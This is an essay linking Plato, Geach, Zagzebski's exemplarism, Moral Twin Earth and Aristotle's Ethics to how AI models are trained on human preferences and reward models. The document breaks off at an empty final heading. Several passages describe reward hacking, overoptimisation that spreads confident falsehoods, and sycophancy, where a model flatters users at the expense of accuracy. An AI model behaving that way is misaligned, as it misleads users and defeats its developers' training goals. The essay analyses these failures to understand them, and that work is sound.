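# Identifying good AI outputs by admiration or preference, without a definition of goodness

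## The question, and how models are trained from preferences

People often judge that one answer, act or person is better than another without being able to say what makes it better. Philosophers have argued since Plato over what such judgements are worth. The question now matters in engineering too, because companies train AI language models (the programs behind chatbots) partly on such judgements. A person looks at two outputs and picks the better one without giving a reason. How well this works depends on the task, the people judging, and what the developer does with their choices.

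Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her father died on Tuesday and asks how to break the news to her six-year-old son. One answer is a short plan. It suggests that she sit down with him somewhere quiet and use the word "died", since a six-year-old may take "Grandpa went to sleep" literally and become afraid of bedtime. It also tells her to expect the same question again tomorrow. The other answer says only that grief is a complex process, that every child is different, and that a qualified professional can offer tailored support. None of this is false, but most readers would choose the plan, and would do so before working out why. If asked for a reason, one reader might mention that the plan is concrete, and another that it helps the mother avoid an easy mistake.

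A developer who wants more answers like the plan could write a definition of a good answer and check each new answer against it. She could point to exemplars, which are people, acts or answers that serve as models of goodness, and ask for more like them. Or she could collect preferences, which are judgements that one option is better than another, with no reason required. Comparing is the easiest task for the judge, but it gives the least information, because someone who prefers one answer to another may think both are bad. Choosing an exemplar also tells the developer that it is good, but not which of its features matter (the plan is not good because it runs to about fifty words). A definition names the features, but it is hard to write one that works. For example, "Be concrete" would allow a concrete answer with the facts wrong.

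### The definition-first puzzle

In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1924), Meno asks Socrates whether virtue can be taught. Socrates replies that he doesn't know what virtue is, so he can't know what it is like, just as someone who has no idea who Meno is can't know whether he is rich or handsome. Meno thinks it is easy to say what virtue is. He says that a man's virtue is to manage the city, help his friends and harm his enemies, that a woman's is to run the house, and that there are others for children, old men and slaves. Socrates complains that he asked for one virtue and got a swarm. He points out that bees differ in size and beauty but are all still bees, and asks what all the virtues have in common.

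The demand has practical stakes in Plato's *Euthyphro* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914). Euthyphro is prosecuting his father for murder. A hired workman had killed a slave in a drunken rage, and the father tied the workman up, threw him into a ditch and sent to Athens for advice. The workman died of hunger and cold before the messenger came back. Euthyphro's relatives think it unholy for a son to prosecute his father, but Euthyphro is certain that it is holy. When Socrates asks him what holiness is, he offers the prosecution as his example. Socrates rejects this answer because he wants the one feature that makes every holy act holy, so that he can use it as a model for judging any act.

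The philosopher Peter Geach attacked this way of proceeding in 1966. According to David Wolfsdorf's *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, Geach took Socrates to believe that you cannot know you are applying a term correctly unless you can give a general criterion for it, and that examples are no use in finding out what the term means. Anyone who accepts both claims needs a definition to identify examples, but cannot use examples to reach one. Geach called this the "Socratic fallacy" and replied, "We know heaps of things without being able to define the terms". Poultry workers, for instance, sort newly hatched chicks by sex using cues that are hard to put into words, and we can check their accuracy once the birds have grown.

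Geach wrote that people who broadly agree on examples of what a word applies to can look for a criterion that fits them, and people who agree on a criterion can use it to test examples. People who agree on neither, he wrote, cannot tell whether they mean the same thing by the word. Working from examples is therefore fine, but it depends on prior agreement about them.

Scholars dispute whether Socrates held this view. Several have argued that he wanted definitions only for borderline cases, like that of Euthyphro's father, and would have agreed that ordinary people can recognize ordinary instances of virtue. Wolfsdorf thinks the texts commit Socrates to something stronger, partly because he rejects common judgments about ordinary cases too. Most Greeks would have considered it just to harm an enemy, and Meno included it in his account of a man's virtue, but in the *Republic* Socrates argues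 that it is never just to harm anyone. This matters for anyone who collects ratings, because raters can agree widely on an easy case and still be wrong.

William Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, denied that there is any fallacy here. On his reading, Plato had a demanding idea of knowledge, on which a person who knows something can also explain it, so inquiry can begin from beliefs that fall short of knowledge. In a passage that Wolfsdorf quotes, Prior compares inquiry to any work of classification. We collect alleged examples, reasonably confident that at least some are genuine, look for a criterion, and then use it to discard the false ones.

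It seems most useful to accept part of each position. Recognition usually comes before definition and can be reliable without it, as Geach argues. But, as Socrates argues, people who rely on recognition alone have nothing to appeal to when they disagree, and no way to discover that they are all wrong when they agree.

The same puzzle arises for exemplars. In *On the Use and Misuse of Moral Exemplars for Self-Improvement*, Amber Carpenter asks, in the *Meno*'s terms, how we will know whom to emulate if we do not already know what is good. Linda Zagzebski answers that we pick out exemplars by admiration, the emotion of seeing a person or act as excellent, usually with some wish to imitate it. Her exemplarism is the theory that moral terms get their meaning from exemplars. Carpenter doubts that this answer would have impressed Plato. He knew how Athens had admired Alcibiades, who talked the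 city into a disastrous expedition to Sicily and then defected to Sparta.

### Scales, rulers and what the gods love

Two other passages of the *Euthyphro* bear on AI training more directly than the demand for a definition does. In one, Socrates asks which disagreements make people enemies. People can settle a disagreement about numbers by arithmetic, about size by measuring, and about weight by weighing. The lasting quarrels are about right and wrong, noble and disgraceful, good and bad. AI researchers would now treat arithmetic, measuring and weighing as independent checks, meaning measures of quality that do not depend on the judge's impression. An answer key for a mathematics problem is such a check, and so is a set of tests that a computer program has to pass, but there is none for the advice to the grieving mother.

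The other passage concerns Euthyphro's second attempt at a definition, that the holy is whatever is dear to the gods. Socrates points out that the gods quarrel, so the same act will be dear to some and hateful to others. Euthyphro revises his definition to what *all* the gods love. Socrates then asks whether they love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Euthyphro answers that they love it because it is holy, which gives up his definition, since their love then can't be what makes it holy.

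Socrates' question to Euthyphro also applies to people comparing chatbot answers. They might prefer an answer because it is good, or it might be good because they prefer it. A developer who takes the first view, as Euthyphro did, treats preferences as evidence of quality, and evidence can mislead. A developer who takes the second view doesn't have that worry, but can't describe a case in which people preferred the worse answer. Studies that compare ratings with an answer key make sense only on the first view.

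### Preference training in three steps

Preference training adjusts a language model so that its outputs score higher with human judges, or with a second model that stands in for them. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by reward, and it traditionally required someone to write the reward as a formula, which is easy for points in a video game but infeasible for a message of condolence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes RLHF as replacing the hand-written reward with a learned model of preferences. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure in three stages.

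Training from preferences begins with raters, the people who compare or score model outputs. The developer gives the language model a prompt, has it produce two answers, and shows both to a rater, who marks the better one. The instructions may name a quality such as helpfulness or harmlessness, but the rater usually decides what that means in each case.

The developer then uses the recorded choices to train a reward model, which assigns a single score to an answer to a given prompt. Training adjusts the model until it tends to give the higher score to the answer that raters chose. A short formula relates the gap between two scores to the chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring answer. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of answers that nobody has read, far more than people could compare.

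Finally, the developer adjusts the language model itself, which generates answers for the reward model to score. A learning algorithm then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Most versions subtract a penalty from the score, and the penalty grows as the language model moves further from its starting point. They do this because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, so its scores are unreliable for text very unlike them.

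*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) credits research on text summarisation with establishing this template for language, and OpenAI's InstructGPT with the pipeline that became standard. InstructGPT's developers first trained the model to imitate example answers, or exemplars, and then collected comparisons. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, drop the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons, treating the probabilities it assigns to answers as an implicit score. These methods are simpler, but they still rely on somebody's choices between outputs.

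No one has to state what a good answer is in any of the three steps. The reward model ends up with something like a working criterion, spread over a very large number of numerical settings, and applies it to cases no rater considered. Socrates wanted a standard he could both examine and check acts against, whereas the reward model's criterion can be used for checking but is very hard to examine. The recorded choices also fit more than one criterion. If the better answers in the data happened to be the longer ones, "good" and "long" explain the choices equally well.

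### Where preferences stand in 2026

Preference training is now one of several ways to train models. *RubricHub* (2026) gives the usual history, in which early work on making models behave well relied mainly on human preferences and training on checkable outcomes came later. With checkable outcomes, a program rewards the model when its mathematical answer is correct or its code passes the tests, without a rater. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback, checkable rewards and rubrics as ways of rewarding a model after its initial training on text. A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an output, usually applied by another language model, so it reintroduces a definition of goodness as a set of separate criteria.

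AI systems can also compare the outputs. The textbook has a section on reinforcement learning from AI feedback and on Constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs by written principles. This still relies on human judgement, because people choose the principles and the model that applies them.

It is hard to establish how large a part human preferences play in any one commercial model. Ghafouri and colleagues call RLHF the dominant paradigm for aligning language models with human values, which fits the research literature but doesn't measure what companies do. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 is more direct evidence. It lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the contents of the training corpus, for both text and images, and says that chats on which users press the thumbs or feedback buttons may be used for training.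 Anthropic does not specify there whether people or AI models supplied the preferences, or how much the preferences mattered relative to everything else. So preferences were still used in training a leading model in July 2026.

Developers still train models on preferences because checkable rewards need a clear right answer. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), on training models to comment on student essays, points out that no single pass-or-fail rule captures the quality of such comments. Preferences can work for this task, but they are subjective and may lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that even in mathematics, verifying an answer doesn't settle what else to reward, such as style or the length of the reasoning.

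### Recognition, recording and pressure

Whether preference training "works" is really three questions, and a good answer to one of them does not carry over to the others.

People can probably recognise the better message to the mother, but most people cannot recognise the better of two long mathematical proofs when one has a subtle gap on the fourth page. They may prefer the proof that sounds more confident. A researcher can check this independently by collecting preferences on problems with known answers and counting how often the preferred answer is correct.

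A rater may recognize which answer is better and still record that judgment poorly, through haste or because the form asks about something else. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Their ratings then disagree even though each rater judges consistently. More fundamentally, the procedure assumes that raters have a preference at all, but they may make up some ratings on the spot because the form requires one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ratings probably do rest on stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. Their doubts concern value-laden and ambiguous cases.

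A reward model that predicts people's preferences well may become unreliable when a developer trains another model to maximise its scores. Imagine a reward model that agrees with people on 95 of every 100 ordinary pairs and goes wrong on the five where a false answer sounds authoritative. It is excellent for choosing between two drafts, but it may be much worse as a target for thousands of rounds of training, because authoritative falsehoods earn high scores and so become more common. The outputs are then no longer like the ordinary pairs, and the 95 per cent figure no longer applies. Researchers call it overoptimisation when real quality stops improving or gets worse as a model is trained further towards a learned score. *Preference learning in shades of gray* reports a growing consensus that, for this reason, reward models must remain stable when used for training as well as being accurate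 on pairs.

On all three questions, the evidence is clearest for mathematics, code and factual questions, where researchers can measure the errors of raters and reward models against an independent check. For these tasks, a developer could also train on the check instead of using raters. Preferences are hardest to replace for condolences, moral advice and most writing, where a researcher who suspects the raters of error can usually only compare their judgements with other people's.

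## The philosophical case for picking out good persons by admiration

Zagzebski (2010), in *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, compares a moral theory to a map. A visitor can't use a city map until she can match something on it with something in front of her. Most modern moral theories connect to the world through an idea such as reason, human nature or pleasure, which their supporters then have to defend. Zagzebski connects hers through people we already admire. She thinks we can be confident that they are admirable before we can explain why.

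### From gold to good persons

Her model is the theory of direct reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. On this theory, we fix what a word stands for by pointing at an instance, so gold is whatever is the same element as *that*. This explains why we say that chemists discovered what gold had been all along, although people had mined and traded it for thousands of years without knowing its atomic structure, and many had believed false things about it. If "gold" had meant "whatever fits our description", better chemistry would have changed what the word referred to. A speaker doesn't have to recognise gold herself, as long as she relies on people in her community who can. Putnam said that he could refer to elm trees although he was not good at recognising them.

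Zagzebski applies this to ethics. A good person is a person like *that*, where "that" picks out someone such as Confucius, Jesus or Francis of Assisi. We pick these people out by admiring them, without needing to know what makes them good. We learn whom to admire from stories and from the reactions of people around us. A community with a mistaken theory of goodness could still succeed in talking about good people, just as people with mistaken theories of gold succeeded in talking about gold.

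On this view, we find out what goodness consists of by examining exemplars, just as chemists found out that water is H2O by examining samples of water. Zagzebski counts stories about exemplars as a form of detailed observation. She also cites psychological research by Lawrence Walker and Karl Hennig, which suggests that exemplars come in three distinct types: just, brave and caring.

She then defines the other main moral terms by reference to these people:

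- A virtue is a trait we admire in an admirable person.
- A right act, in given circumstances, is the act that an admirable person would think the balance of reasons favours.
- A duty is an act that an admirable person would feel compelled to do, and would feel guilty about leaving undone.
- A good state of affairs is one that admirable people aim at.
- A good life is one that admirable people desire.

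Each definition contains a hidden "like that", so an investigator who uses it knows where to look but not what she will find. Zagzebski (2013), in *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, allows that the Dalai Lama, Confucius and the Greek heroes may have no interesting core in common, in which case "good person" would be more like "tasty drink" than like "water". She thinks it more plausible that there are several ways of being good.

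Her 2017 book tightened some of the definitions. According to Birondo's (2017) review, also titled *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, a virtue must now be a deep and lasting acquired trait. It must include a disposition to feel a certain emotion, which moves the person towards an end that she reliably reaches. The book also assigns judgements of duty to people with practical wisdom, because an admirably brave person might have poor judgement.

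### How far admiration can be trusted

This approach fails if we admire the wrong people. Zagzebski assumes that admiration is generally trustworthy when it withstands our own reflection and other people's criticism. She says this does not guarantee that we admire the right people, but we also rely on eyesight and memory without a guarantee. Birondo reports that in the book, reflection means checking over time whether the emotion still fits with everything else one thinks and feels.

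The book's three main exemplars are a hero, a sage and a saint, and the saint became a test of this condition. The hero is Leopold Socha, a sewer inspector and former thief who hid Jews in the sewers of Lwów during the Nazi occupation, and the sage is Confucius. The saint is Jean Vanier, who founded L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without disabilities live together. Szutta (2022), in *Czy możliwe jest ufundowanie teorii etycznej na emocji podziwu?* ("Is it possible to found an ethical theory on the emotion of admiration?"), notes that Vanier later faced well-documented accusations of sexually exploiting women he worked with and making them psychologically dependent on him. L'Arche's leadership announced the results of an independent inquiry in early 2020.

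Szutta thinks the case casts doubt on the theory without refuting it, because Zagzebski never claimed that a saint can do no wrong. The case also shows that reflection can correct a hasty reaction to what we know about someone but can't reveal what he has hidden. Zagzebski was writing a book about whom to admire and had reflected on Vanier more carefully than most people would, yet she still admired him because the damning facts were not yet public.

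The comparison with gold also fails here, as Zagzebski acknowledges. If everyone had always pointed at brass and called it "gold", then "gold" would be the word for brass, and nobody would have made a mistake. Admiration, however, can be misplaced, so she concedes that a community could be so wrong about its exemplars that "even its concept of the good is mistaken". Three years later she wrote that we could not be mistaken about most exemplars, for the same reason that we could not be mistaken about most water. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the choice between them matters most when communities disagree.

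### Why persons and not acts

Zagzebski builds her theory on exemplary people rather than exemplary acts or whole lives. She says exemplary acts exist, but pointing to a few of them would not help much in building a comprehensive theory. She finds whole lives more promising, but others can imitate only some features of a good life, whereas we can imitate admirable people in whatever respect we admire them.

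Zagzebski later explained more fully why we should be cautious about copying an exemplar's acts. The same act may differ in moral value depending on whether a foolish or a wise person performs it, so we should try to acquire the exemplar's character first. Zagzebski admires Robert Falcon Scott, who died on his expedition to the South Pole. She has no wish to go there, but she wants to be the kind of person who could do such a thing.

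This limits how far her argument applies to AI training, because a rater who compares two chatbot answers is judging something much closer to an act than to a person. An experienced hospice nurse who advised the grieving mother to use the word "died" would be drawing on a habit of noticing what a particular child can understand, and would say something different to the parent of a two-year-old. A rater who prefers the chatbot answer with that advice hasn't seen whether the chatbot has such a habit. A model trained on the rater's choice might learn the tact behind the advice, or it might only learn to be blunt. A developer who examined the model's answers across many situations would be judging something closer to a character.

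Zagzebski's definition of a right act also suggests asking what an exemplary person would do in the model's place. But she admits that an exemplar might never be in that place. Her example is someone who makes conflicting promises, lies to get out of one, and now has to lie again to keep the other. No exemplar would have ended up in this situation. She replies by drawing on Aristotle's advice that cowards aim at foolhardiness, and suggests that people far from virtue do better to imitate someone a little better than they are. A chatbot raises the same problem for a different reason. An excellent doctor can examine a patient before she reassures him, but a chatbot that copied her reassurance without being able to examine him would give bad advice.

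### Kant's objection

Kant thought that moral theories should not begin from examples. *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective* (Stueber, 2023) opens with a passage from the *Groundwork* in which Kant says that we must judge every example by moral principles before we can know whether it is fit to serve as a model. He applies this even to Jesus, whom he says we recognise as holy only by comparing him with an ideal of moral perfection that we already have. If Kant is right, Zagzebski is wrong to put examples before principles.

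Her reply, as Stueber reconstructs it, is that we can admire someone without first judging them admirable. When we feel admiration, we see the person as admirable, much as we can see that a friend is upset without consulting a list of signs. The feeling can be inappropriate, and we can correct it, but we don't need a concept of goodness to have it.

Stueber thinks that this leaves the problem unsolved. People admire athletes, musicians and the rich as well as the good, so something has to separate moral admiration from the rest, and an ideal of moral perfection is the obvious candidate. He remembers that when he was growing up in Germany in the 1970s, every boy admired the footballer Gerd Müller. The boys had good reasons to pretend to be Müller, but not sufficient reasons to become him, because nobody has to be a footballer. Moral demands aren't optional like this. If admiring a brave person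 gives me reasons I can't decline, and admiring a footballer doesn't, the difference has to come from something besides admiration. Zagzebski answers that emulating a moral exemplar involves taking up that person's point of view and reasons for acting. Stueber replies that I can imagine someone's reasons without their becoming mine.

Stueber also cites psychological evidence that three-year-olds already know that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Children understand only later that an act can be better than duty requires, and moral admiration depends on that understanding. This counts against any claim that children's morality begins with admiration. It is weaker evidence about justification, as Stueber recognises, because we might learn a rule first and discover what justifies it much later.

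Szutta similarly argues that we admire people because they display moral values we already recognise, so we do not discover those values through admiration. An exemplarist's best answer is probably to accept this but distinguish recognising a value from being able to state it. A person might recognise integrity as poultry workers recognise the sex of a chick, without being able to say how. That would preserve the claim that we can find good people without a definition of goodness. But a chick's sex becomes clear as it grows up, and nothing comparable happens with exemplars. We can learn more about a person, as people did with Vanier, but we still have to decide what the new facts show about that person's goodness.

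### Whose admiration

Robert Roberts and Michael Spezio object that some admiration is evil. They argue that good admiration both requires and encourages virtue in the admirer, so it can't be the only foundation for moral concepts. A bully may admire another bully for never backing down. If we discount his admiration because he is a bully, we are using a moral judgement to decide whose admiration to trust, and admiration was supposed to come before such judgements.

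Zagzebski can reply that we gradually learn to admire well from other people's reactions. A child starts with rough admiration for whoever is strong or kind to her, hears better stories, meets people who admire differently, and improves. No one in this process needs to be fully virtuous at the start. This reply seems right only if the people correcting the learner don't share the learner's faults. Stueber doubts that we can count on this, since people tend to trust members of their own group and share their feelings. Most of the world considers Hitler a monster, but that would not sway a Nazi who doesn't think most people's reactions matter.

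A community can leave such questions about gold to experts. Someone who can't tell gold from brass can take her ring to an assayer, whose tests come out the same whether or not she trusts him. It is much less clear who the experts on goodness would be. *Moral Exemplarity* (2024), an article in the *Journal of Religious Ethics*, traces the trouble with exemplarism to this borrowed theory of meaning. Zagzebski wants the ability to identify exemplars to be as widespread as possible, because people who leave it to others miss out on moral understanding. Her theory leaves open whose sense of good and bad to trust, but a developer who hires raters has to partly decide this when choosing whose preferences to collect.

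### Moral Twin Earth

Putnam supported his theory with a thought experiment about a planet exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical structure, XYZ. When its inhabitants say "water", they mean XYZ. If one of them says "water is XYZ" and one of us says "water is H2O", the two speakers don't disagree, because each is talking about the liquid on their own planet.

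In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons asked whether moral words work the way "water" does. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives a version of their case. Suppose that "right" refers to whatever property of actions governs our praise and blame, and that on Earth this property is maximising happiness. On Moral Twin Earth people praise and blame much as we do, but the property that governs their practice is conformity to Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only in ways that they could will everyone to act. Suppose an Earthling says it is right to break a promise when this makes people happier overall, and a Twin Earthling says it is wrong. If "right" worked like "water", they would be referring to different properties and so would not be disagreeing. Most people feel that the two really do disagree about what to do, and Horgan and Timmons conclude that direct reference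 is the wrong theory for moral words.

They aimed the argument at the philosopher Richard Boyd, who held that moral words refer to whatever properties causally regulate our use of them. Zagzebski says she does not use that kind of causal theory, but her theory still invites the same question, because two communities could admire different people. She answers in a note that if one group routinely points to brutal, greedy and envious people when it says "good person", and another points to compassionate and generous ones, the two groups disagree about what "good" means. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses a similar reply, that we should accept that the two communities do not really disagree, whatever our intuitions.

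The problem with this reply is that if the brutal community means something else by "good", it makes no mistake in calling its cruellest members good, just as Twin Earthlings make no mistake about water. Zagzebski's earlier concession that a whole community can be wrong is better, because it lets us say that the brutal community is wrong about who is good. But it implies that some people deserve admiration and others do not, whatever anyone feels. The 2017 book appears to accept this, since Birondo quotes it as saying that wrong acts and duties do not depend on the existence of wise exemplars. Admiration is then evidence of goodness, as preferences were for the developer who sided with Euthyphro, and we need a way to tell when to trust it.

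Birondo raises the same worry about disagreements between cultures. He says the theory had better not imply that "some kind of cosmic Gallup poll" settles who is admirable. Zagzebski's official answer is that admiration upon reflection settles it, but two cultures might each reflect carefully and still admire different people.

According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, defenders of theories like Boyd's usually either explain away the intuition that the two communities disagree or develop a different account of moral language. Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk the intuition in 2013, and Horgan and Timmons defended it against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* offers an Aristotelian solution, on which a morally good person is good *as a human being*, so human nature fixes what "good" refers to. This would suit exemplarism in one way,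 because communities that admire different people share a human nature and could both be measured against it. But we would then have to work out what human nature requires, and exemplarism was meant to let us begin without settling such questions.

A practical difficulty remains even if philosophers settle what the words mean. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) describes an imaginary visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows both what is right and what is right in the Twin Earth sense. She still has to decide which of the two to act on, and she can't settle that with a theory of meaning. Developers can face a similar choice. If raters in two countries consistently prefer different answers to a question about caring for elderly parents, "better" may mean something slightly different in each place, but the developer still has to choose what to train on.

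### A formal version for machines

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, translated exemplarism into a formal logic that a computer can reason with. They set out a first version in May 2018, in *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*, and a fuller one in December 2018, in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*.

They begin by giving each state of the world a utility, a number for how good or bad it is at each moment. An act starts some states and ends others. The total utility of an act at time *t* is the utility of the states it starts minus the utility of the states it ends, summed over every moment from *t* + 1 to some horizon *H*. Suppose a woman selling a bicycle tells the buyer that its brakes are worn. This starts a state in which the buyer knows about the brakes, worth 3 a day, and ends one in which she could expect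 the full price, worth 1 a day. Over a horizon of ten days, the total utility is 10 × (3 − 1) = 20.

One agent admires another's act if it believes that someone else performed the act earlier and that the act's total utility was above zero, and if it is "pleased". Govindarajulu and colleagues take the last condition from a psychological model of emotion and leave it undefined. The May version also required that the act start nothing bad, so nobody could admire a rescuer who broke her arm pulling a child out of a river. The December version dropped that requirement, which was a clear improvement, because heroic acts usually involve some harm or loss to the hero.

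If an agent admires someone at least *n* times, that person becomes its exemplar. The agent then watches the exemplar for traits, each of which pairs a type of situation with a type of action. It finds these by generalising. If the exemplar is honest when talking with Jack and with Jill, the agent replaces the names with a variable and gets the rule "be honest when talking with anyone", which it then follows itself. The researchers chose this method because people seem to learn virtues from one or a few cases, whereas the statistical methods behind most modern AI need many.

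Their demonstration uses a marketplace. A seller has one new item and one old item and describes both accurately. A second agent observes this, learns a form of honesty, and describes a third item accurately when someone asks about it. The program took 3.6 seconds. It is a small test, and the researchers supplied a good deal in advance, including the second agent's view of the seller as an exemplar. The rule it learned is narrower than ordinary honesty. It requires the agent to say what it believes to be true about an item only if the agent also believes that saying so has positive utility, meaning that it does more good than harm.

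The formal version departs from Zagzebski's theory at its most important step, where she wanted admiration to come first and moral concepts to follow from it. In the formal version, the agent has to work out that an act did more good than harm before it can admire the act, which is the order Kant and Szutta insist on. Govindarajulu and colleagues leave the question of where the utilities come from to future research. A developer who could write down the utilities would already have a measure of good and bad consequences, and could use it to score a machine's acts directly.

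The learner is also less selective than Zagzebski's. She counts a trait as a virtue only if we admire it, but this learner adopts any trait it believes its exemplar has. If it had admired Leopold Socha's rescues and had also watched him steal often enough earlier in his life, it would learn both habits. On this account, a virtuous agent is one that at least *n* others treat as an exemplar, and a virtue is a trait that at least *n* virtuous agents share. These definitions are quite close to the poll that Birondo warned about, and they lack the reflection that Zagzebski relies on to correct it.

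The group developed its May version into the December paper, where it still listed uncertainty and realistic case studies as future work. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) reached a related proposal by a different route, through Aristotle and reinforcement learning. They suggest that a machine could form its sense of reward from other people's reactions, reflection on its own past actions, and observation of moral exemplars. They argue that imitating exemplars could solve the problem of giving machines human values that nobody can fully write down. This would work only if someone chose the exemplars well.

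## Aristotle's warnings about what people admire

Choosing exemplars well is hard because people admire many things besides goodness. Aristotle warns about this in several separate passages of the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

Aristotle doesn't object to judging without a definition. In Book II, chapter 9, he writes that it's hard to work out by reasoning how far someone may stray from the right degree of anger before he deserves blame, and that "the decision rests with perception". In Book I, chapter 4, which the textbook chapter *Aristotle on the Goal of Human Life* reprints, he says that a student with good habits can start from the fact that something is so, and doesn't yet need the reason. Geach could have agreed with that. But people with bad habits also judge by perception, and Aristotle warns about what they, and often the rest of us, mistake for excellence.

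### Awe and false expertise

Aristotle gives the first warning in the same chapter. Most people, he says, think happiness is something obvious, like pleasure, wealth or honour, and the same man may name health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor. But people also know they are ignorant about happiness, so they admire anyone who proclaims "some great ideal that is above their comprehension".

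Listeners who can't follow a speech seem to judge it by how grand it sounds, because they can't tell whether it is deep or empty. Knowing our own ignorance makes us easier to impress when it should make us cautious, because we take our failure to understand as a sign of the speaker's superiority. Suppose the grieving mother's chatbot had told her that her son must "integrate the loss into his emerging narrative self". A rater who knows little about children might blame their own lack of expertise for not understanding this. A child psychologist would notice that it gives the mother nothing to say to a six-year-old.

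Aristotle explains the difference between these two raters a chapter earlier, where he says that each of us judges well the things we know. An educated person knows, among other things, how much precision to expect. Aristotle says it is as foolish to accept merely probable reasoning from a mathematician as to demand proofs from an orator. A rater without this knowledge may reward false precision, such as an answer that tells the mother that children accept a death after eleven weeks.

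In Book IV, chapter 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes the same weakness from the boaster's side. He says that people who boast for gain claim skills that others value and whose absence is hard to detect, such as those of a seer, a sage or a physician. A man who pretends to be a wrestler eventually has to wrestle, but many of a false physician's patients will recover anyway. People therefore gain most from faking expertise where there is no independent check, which is also where developers most need preferences.

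Modesty can also mislead. Aristotle finds people attractive when they moderately understate their merits, and mentions that Socrates denied having qualities that bring a good reputation. But he thinks conspicuous modesty can be a form of boasting, like the Spartans' plain dress. Chatbots often warn that they may be wrong. The warning is useful if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong, but a rater who sees one answer at a time can't tell whether it does.

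### Pleasure and flattery

In Book II, chapter 9, Aristotle says that we should guard against pleasure most of all, because we do not judge it impartially. He recommends that we treat it as the Trojan elders treat Helen in the *Iliad*, where they admit that she is astonishingly beautiful but still say she should go home. In Book III, chapter 4, he explains the error: pleasure "appears a good when it is not", so we choose what is pleasant, believing it is good. This is more serious than weakness of will, in which someone eats the cake while knowing that he shouldn't, because a judge who makes this mistake doesn't know he has made it. If a developer asked him whether he had chosen the better answer or just the more enjoyable one, he would sincerely say the better one.

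Aristotle says in Book VIII, chapter 8, that most people love flattery because they would rather be loved than love. A flatterer is a friend in an inferior position, or pretends to be one, and pretends to love more than he is loved. Being loved feels much like being honoured, which most people want. He adds that people who want honour from good and knowledgeable judges are trying to confirm their good opinion of themselves. Flattery can feel like the same confirmation, even though the flatterer would give the praise whether or not it was deserved.

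AI researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In Book IV, chapter 6, Aristotle distinguishes the obsequious man from the flatterer. The obsequious man praises everything and never opposes anyone, because he thinks he has a duty to cause no pain. The flatterer does the same for money. Aristotle has no name for the man who falls between these two and the quarrelsome man, but this man behaves much as a good friend would. He prefers to be pleasant, but he will cause a small pain to prevent a disgrace or an injury, or for the sake of a great pleasure later.

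Suppose a best man shows a chatbot his wedding speech the day before the wedding, and it includes a long story about the groom's former girlfriend. He will be more pleased by an answer that calls the speech hilarious than by one that tells him to cut the story, though after the wedding he will much prefer the second. If he rates the answers before the wedding, his ratings will reflect the small pain of being criticized but not the disgrace that the criticism prevented.

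In Book IV, chapter 8, Aristotle doubts that we can define even a good joker as someone who delights his hearers, since different people find different things pleasant. He also complains that people call mere buffoons witty because they find them attractive.

A pleasant answer can still be a good one. Aristotle thinks that a good person is both pleasant and useful to his friends, and a message of condolence that gave no comfort would be a bad message. In Book II, he advises us to notice what we personally enjoy too much and lean the other way, as people straighten a bent stick by bending it past the middle. A developer could do something similar by marking down answers that praise the user, but it is harder to tell when she has started to reward coldness than to see when a stick is straight.

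Judges are also biased in different directions. Aristotle observes in Book II, chapter 8, that a coward calls a brave man rash, while a rash man calls him a coward, because each compares the brave man with himself. Two raters might likewise condemn the same well-judged answer for opposite faults, one calling it harsh and the other evasive. Averaging their ratings could cancel the errors, but only if the developer happened to hire about as many raters of each kind.

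### Wealth, power and copied manners

Aristotle's discussion of honour in Book IV, chapter 3, centres on the great-souled man, whom the translator W. D. Ross calls "the proud man". This man rightly thinks himself worthy of great things. Aristotle insists that he must be good, because honour is the prize of virtue. Yet people also honour the well-born, the rich and the powerful, because they are in a superior position and people give more honour to anything that is superior in something good. They then honour the owner for the good thing he has. Aristotle says that only the good man deserves honour, though he admits that people think more highly of a good man who is also rich.

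Aristotle says that people who have wealth or power without virtue imitate the great-souled man. They can't copy his virtuous acts, so they copy his contempt for others, without his grounds for it. Aristotle also says that the great-souled man has a slow step, a deep voice and a level way of speaking, because someone who takes few things seriously is unlikely to hurry or get excited. If so, the manner is some evidence of the character, but anyone who notices the connection can adopt the manner without having the character.

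Much the same is true of a calm, authoritative tone in writing. Among doctors, it may be a fair sign of experience, since nervous beginners find it hard to keep up. But a language model can produce this tone as easily for a false answer as for a true one, so the tone of its answers is no sign of their accuracy.

Expense can impress people in a similar way. In Book IV, chapter 2, Aristotle describes a vulgar man who gives a club dinner on the scale of a wedding banquet and dresses the chorus of a comedy in purple. He spends a great deal where he should spend little, because he thinks people admire him for it. The magnificent man also spends large sums, but on occasions that deserve them. Similarly, a chatbot answer with four headings and a table may suit a question about moving abroad, but it is excessive for a question about how long to boil an egg.

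### The good person as the measure

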